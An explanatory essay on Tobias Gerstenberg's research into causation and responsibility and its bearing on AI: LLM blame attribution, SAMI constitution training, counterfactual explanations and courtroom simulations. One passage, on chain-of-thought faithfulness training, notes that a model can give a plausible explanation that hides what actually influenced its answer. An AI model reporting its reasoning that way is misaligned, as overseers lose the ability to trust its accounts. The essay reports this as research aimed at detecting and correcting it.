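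CogGym does not show whether newer models still judge teammates by force. Two independent papers from 2026 address responsibility more directly. In one, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models did not fully agree with human judgments, though larger models agreed more. The human judgments came from only two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

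Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of some of the models to detect, for example, whether a character had acted intentionally or could have prevented the harm. The classifiers could detect some of these features, and artificially strengthening or weakening those features shifted the models' judgments in the direction that psychological theory predicts. This is some evidence against the idea that language models don't represent what a person could have done. They may represent it but give it less weight than people do when the question is about lifting a box.

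*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares how pairs of people and pairs of language-model agents divided credit for a harvest and blame for a capture. Among people, the partner in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. Among the agents, the partner in the safer position took 43% of each. Here, too, people and models differed more over blame than over credit.

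### Learning a group's norms

A company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow, but the list will reflect its writers' preferences and won't cover every case. Gerstenberg's two papers on training start from this problem. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tried having an assistant work out a group's norms by watching its members. Gerstenberg is the eighth of nine authors.

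The experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Copies of GPT-4 played the users and followed a hidden instruction, such as to make selfish offers. After each round, another copy read the record of play and rewrote the assistant's policy in plain words, without changing the model's weights.

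In 20 simulations with no human participants, the assistant's offers closely matched the users' after a single revision. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish assistant. But an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars was not reliably selfish with grams of medicine, and its offers drifted back toward the altruistic default the researchers had given it. The test was also easy because selfish users always offered nothing and altruistic users always offered everything.

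### Training a model to follow a constitution

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, returned to written principles and this time did change a model's weights. Gerstenberg is fifth of six authors, ahead of Noah Goodman. Their method, SAMI, needs no human ratings of answers and no examples of good ones. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and assumes that such a model already has some weak sense of what following a principle looks like. The training strengthens that link:

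1. A second language model writes principles and their opposites, such as "be concise" and "be long-winded". Choosing one version of each principle gives a constitution.
2. For each query, the program draws two constitutions, and the model in training writes a response under each.
3. The program calculates how probable each response is under each constitution, which gives a two-by-two table.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that each response becomes most probable under its own constitution.
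5. The improved model writes new responses, and the process repeats, for three rounds in all.

Suppose that the query asks for a summary of a post. Any exact wording is extremely improbable, so the invented numbers below are in some tiny unit:

| Response | Under "be concise" | Under "be long-winded" |
|---|---|---|
| A, written under "be concise" | 6 | 4 |
| B, written under "be long-winded" | 3 | 5 |

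The matching pairs lie on the diagonal. Response A has 6/10 of its row total under its own constitution, and response B has 5/8. "Be concise" has 6/9 of its column total from its own response, and "be long-winded" has 5/9. The training loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these four shares, about 0.49. If the constitutions made no difference, every share would be 1/2 and the loss would be 0.69. If training changed A's row to 8 and 2 and B's row to 1 and 7, the loss would fall to 0.18.

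A lower loss means that the constitution and the response reveal more about each other. This is the "mutual information" of the title, and the calculation gives a lower bound on it.

The table does not rank concise summaries above long-winded ones. The model learns to follow whichever constitution it is given, so the user has to choose a good one. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could equally help a model follow harmful principles.

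The researchers first tried SAMI on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with queries that called for helpful or harmless replies. For 250 queries of each kind, GPT-4 chose which of two replies better fitted the constitution. The researchers corrected for length, because GPT-4 might have favored longer replies. After three rounds, the SAMI model beat the base model on 66% of the helpfulness queries and 77% of the harmlessness queries.

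Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, which had gone through standard training on how to respond to users, was a harder comparison. The SAMI model won 54% and 57% of the time against it. With 250 queries, the standard error is about three percentage points, so 54% is barely distinguishable from a tie. On summaries, the SAMI model lost to the instruction-tuned version, winning 47% or 44% of the time depending on which model had written the principles.

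Larger models gave more encouraging results. Mixtral 8x7B, trained on principles from the weaker Mistral model, wrote summaries that beat Mistral's 65% of the time, although it had been slightly ahead before training. The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B on fifteen varied principles, including "talk like a pirate", and tested it on five new ones. It beat its base version on 63% of summaries under the new principles, or 67% when it could reason first, so it had learned something about following principles in general.

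The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4 was the judge. No human readers checked its choices, and in MoCa it had weighed several moral factors differently from people. It also had to decide only which reply better fitted the constitution. When asked how to pick a lock, for example, the base model began listing tools, while the SAMI model replied that lock picking is illegal in most jurisdictions and suggested a locksmith. GPT-4 did not have to judge whether the legal claim was true.

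The experiments also don't show whether SAMI would improve a large model already fully trained to follow instructions, or whether its effects would last through a long conversation or when a user tries hard to get around the principles. Training for too long could make a model produce gibberish, so the researchers used few updates. Developers have since made much more extensive use of written principles, as Anthropic has with the constitution for its Claude models, but they use their own training methods.

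## Interviews and published arguments about AI

In his public comments on AI, Gerstenberg has concentrated on causation and explanation rather than training methods such as SAMI. Most of these comments come from two interviews with Stanford HAI. In June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said that robots and other AI systems need to understand people to be useful, and should "maybe operate with a similar model of causality". In May 2024, after his first papers on language models, he gave a fuller argument in *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?*

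### The argument from explanation

Gerstenberg's argument starts from what people mean when they ask why something happened:

1. When people hear that A caused B, they take it to mean that B would not have happened without A.
2. If an AI system uses causal words in some other way, or cannot work out what would have happened otherwise, its explanations will not make sense to people.
3. An AI system that explains things to people will therefore probably need causal models like theirs, which it can use to work through how events might have gone differently.

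Suppose a bank's AI system gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan. The applicant will assume that a higher income would have got her the loan. But the system may name whichever fact counted most against her, and her debts alone might have been enough for a refusal. She could spend a year raising her income and be refused again.

People do not always use "cause" so simply. In Gerstenberg's preemption clips, they held the first ball responsible even though the outcome would have happened without it. An AI system would need to learn such exceptions too, which makes the task harder but does not undermine the argument.

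A true counterfactual can also be a useless explanation. A car crash would not have happened without the Big Bang, but nobody would accept the Big Bang as the reason for it. Gerstenberg therefore wants AI systems to select among causes as people do. In July 2025, he gave a conference tutorial with two computer scientists. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) divides explanation into identifying causes and communicating them. Someone who arrives late and blames a missed bus has done both, since the listener can infer that the person would have been on time if they had caught the bus.

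In 2021, Gerstenberg also linked causal models to interpretability (people's ability to understand why a system produced a given output) and to accountability. He said that most deep learning systems at the time had no causal model. He warned that a system with the wrong causal model would produce strange counterfactuals. For example, a system that had learned that umbrellas cause rain would conclude that banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry.

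### Does a good explanation require human-like reasoning?

The argument shows that AI systems should use causal words as people do, but it is less clear that they must also reason like people. For example, a crash investigator's software could use equations that no driver has in mind to calculate what would have happened at a lower speed. A separate program could then choose the words, perhaps using Beller and Gerstenberg's model of when people say "caused", "enabled" or "affected". The explanation would be useful if the calculation was right and people understood the words.

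Explaining a crash also differs from explaining an AI system's own decision. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the use of counterfactuals in causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, with their use in explainable AI. Researchers in both fields consider what would have happened under different circumstances, but they use and interpret the answers differently. The refused applicant needs to know what would have changed the bank system's decision, which she could not learn even from a perfect understanding of how income affects repayment.

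One way to judge such an explanation is by whether it helps an observer predict what the system would do if the input changed. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning that passes this kind of test. In some trials, the question includes a cue that points toward one of two answers. The model has to mention the cue if it affected the answer, and must not attribute the answer to the cue if it didn't.

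The score for these trials is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the observer, itself a language model, detects a cue's influence, and how often it correctly finds none. If the model's explanations named the cue every time and the observer always accepted them, the rates would be 1 and 0, and the score would be 0. The training raised the scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A model that reasoned unlike any person could still do well on this test if it reported what had affected its answers, while one that gave a plausible, human-sounding explanation would fail if it left out the real influence.

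Tsirtsis and colleagues also point out that an ordinary language model cannot show what it would have written if an earlier word had been different. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a sampling program picks one at random. If a researcher changes an earlier word and runs the program again, the random choices change too, so the researcher cannot separate the effect of the edit from chance.

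The tutorial presents a solution by Chatzi and colleagues, who keep the random part fixed. For each possible word *t*, the program adds a random number *U* to the logarithm of the word's probability *D*, and then picks the word with the highest total:

chosen word = the *t* with the largest value of log *D*(*t*) + *U*(*t*)

Suppose that a model has written that its favorite color is blue, "the color of the sea". The table shows what happens if a researcher changes "blue" to "green" and keeps the same random numbers (all the numbers are invented):

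| Next word | Random number | Probability after "blue" | Total | Probability after "green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −2.00 |
| sky | 0.2 | 0.30 | −1.00 | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| trees | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The model would have written "trees". Researchers can use the same method to look for bias. In one of the tutorial's examples, a model generates a fictional employee called Jamie, a 28-year-old man who works as a software engineer. Researchers can change "man" to "woman", keep the same random numbers, and see whether Jamie would still have been an engineer or would have become a nurse, for example. This doesn't require the model to understand causation, because the researchers work out the counterfactual from outside the model.

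Human-like reasoning is therefore not strictly necessary for a useful explanation, but it may still be the most practical way to get human-like answers in unfamiliar situations. The models that Gerstenberg later helped to test on the box-lifting task wrote fluent English but assigned credit based on force, whereas people based it on effort. Learning how people talk about responsibility had not been enough to make the models judge it as people do. Gerstenberg himself made a cautious claim in 2024, saying that AI systems would "likely" need human-like causal reasoning to emulate human thought in important ways.

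### Simulations as legal evidence

Gerstenberg's most specific concern in the 2024 interview was about the use of AI-made videos in trials. Prosecutors who blame a crash on a driver's speeding, for example, might show the jury a video of what would have happened at a lower speed. Jurors may believe the video because it looks real, but the lawyers on either side could have made 100 others with different endings, and the jury would not know how uncertain the one it saw was.

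Some simple arithmetic shows how easily the ending can change. In an invented case, a car is traveling at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when a pedestrian steps out 100 feet ahead and freezes. The driver brakes too late. The distance the car needs to stop is its speed times the driver's reaction time, plus the braking distance. If the brakes slow the car by 23 feet per second each second, the results are:

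| Speed | Stopping distance with a 1.5-second reaction | Stopping distance with a 1.2-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 163 feet | 145 feet |
| 35 mph | 134 feet | 119 feet |
| 30 mph | 108 feet | 95 feet |
| 25 mph | 84 feet | 73 feet |

At the speed limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian with the slower reaction but would have stopped in time with the faster one. If the camera did not show when the driver noticed the pedestrian, each side could make a realistic video that fitted the footage and supported its own case.

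As a remedy, Gerstenberg proposes that each legal team have a fact finder who runs many simulations and reports the uncertainty. (In law, "fact finder" ordinarily means the judge or jury, but Gerstenberg uses it for someone who prepares evidence.) The fact finder might testify, for example, that there was a 98% chance the car's speed contributed to the crash.

The idea comes from *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models* (2023), a workshop paper that Gerstenberg wrote with Lara Kirfel, Thomas Icard and Robert MacCoun of Stanford Law School. The paper describes a future kind of AI system that would gather evidence such as security footage, sound recordings and witness statements, build a 3D reconstruction of the event, and then simulate how things could have gone differently. No single system could do all this in 2023. A journal version, *When AI meets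 counterfactuals*, followed in 2025.

Kirfel and colleagues suggest ways to check the reconstruction. If several cameras recorded a crash, the system could reconstruct it without one of the videos and then compare the result with that video. It could also use the start of a clip to predict the rest.

These checks test the system's account of what happened, but there is no footage of what would have happened at 30 mph. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem that several causal models can fit the same observations but imply different counterfactuals. When nobody can verify the assumptions behind a counterfactual, the paper recommends reporting uncertainty or a range of answers instead of one confident simulation.

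This supports Gerstenberg's call to report uncertainty, but it also shows why a figure such as 98% could mislead a jury. In the invented case, if the fact finder treats every reaction time from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds as equally likely, the car stops in time at 30 mph in about 63% of the simulations. With a range of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, it stops in time in all of them, and running more simulations would not show which range was right.

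Kirfel and colleagues address this problem better than the interview's single percentage does. They want both sides to have equal access to the system, before trial and in court, and to be able to run each other's simulations with different assumptions. The defense could then show the jury how much the result depended on the driver's reaction time.

Someone must also decide which counterfactual to simulate. Asking what would have happened if the driver had been going slower doesn't specify how much slower, or from what point on the road. Kirfel and colleagues suggest changing as little as possible, so the simulated car slows only to the speed limit, and only from where the limit begins. Another option is to simulate several speeds and report the range of outcomes. Where there is no clear limit, they suggest using "normal" behavior, which combines what people usually do with what they are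 supposed to do. The two can conflict, as on a road where most drivers go too fast.

The choice needs more care when the simulation changes what a person did. Kirfel and colleagues think simulations could replace the law's vague "reasonable person" with a range of reasonable actions. They would not let a lawyer blame a pedestrian for failing to predict a speeding car's exact path, since no human could have done so. A simulation would also have to allow for disabilities and local customs.

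Gerstenberg worries about bias in these simulations and about who could afford them. A reconstruction might correctly show a teenager looking at a phone while crossing the road. But when the system simulates how the teenager could have acted differently, it might rely on a stereotype and make the teenager careless in other ways too. Kirfel and colleagues recommend plain, featureless figures at this stage, limits on what users can simulate, and audits of whether the system treats different groups fairly. They also want clear guidelines for using simulations in court. Gerstenberg does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI, pausing its development or regulating it more generally.

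He also sees uses for counterfactual simulations outside the courtroom. Insurance companies often have to decide who was at fault in an accident, and people already make 3D reconstructions of accidents from phone and security videos. Claims adjusters could add counterfactual simulations to these reconstructions.

Asked about deepfakes, Gerstenberg said that AI would obviously make them much easier to produce, but he distinguished faked facts from simulated counterfactuals. He said people are fairly cautious about disputing facts but argue freely over counterfactuals, such as whether a country would have been better off without a war, and some make extreme claims, because nobody can ever find out. He expects people to start supporting such claims with AI-generated videos as these become easier to make.

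### The lab's view of AI's abilities

On its website, the Causality in Cognition Lab acknowledges AI's "tremendous potential" but says people are "still unrivaled in their intuitive understanding of how the world works". The statement is undated but was on the site in July 2026.

Four months later, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of tasks that most people find easy. They gave 18 models 544 questions, built from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

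A stricter standard inevitably lowers scores somewhat. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The results still show that even the best models sometimes fail at simple tasks.

However, they are weak evidence for or against the lab's claim because only 8 of the 544 questions are about causal and counterfactual reasoning and another 16 are about everyday physics. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming.

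CogGym is more relevant, but Gemini's low scores on its physics videos measure how closely the model's answers matched people's, not whether they were correct. The few accuracy figures for CogGym covered more than physics and showed no clear lead for people.
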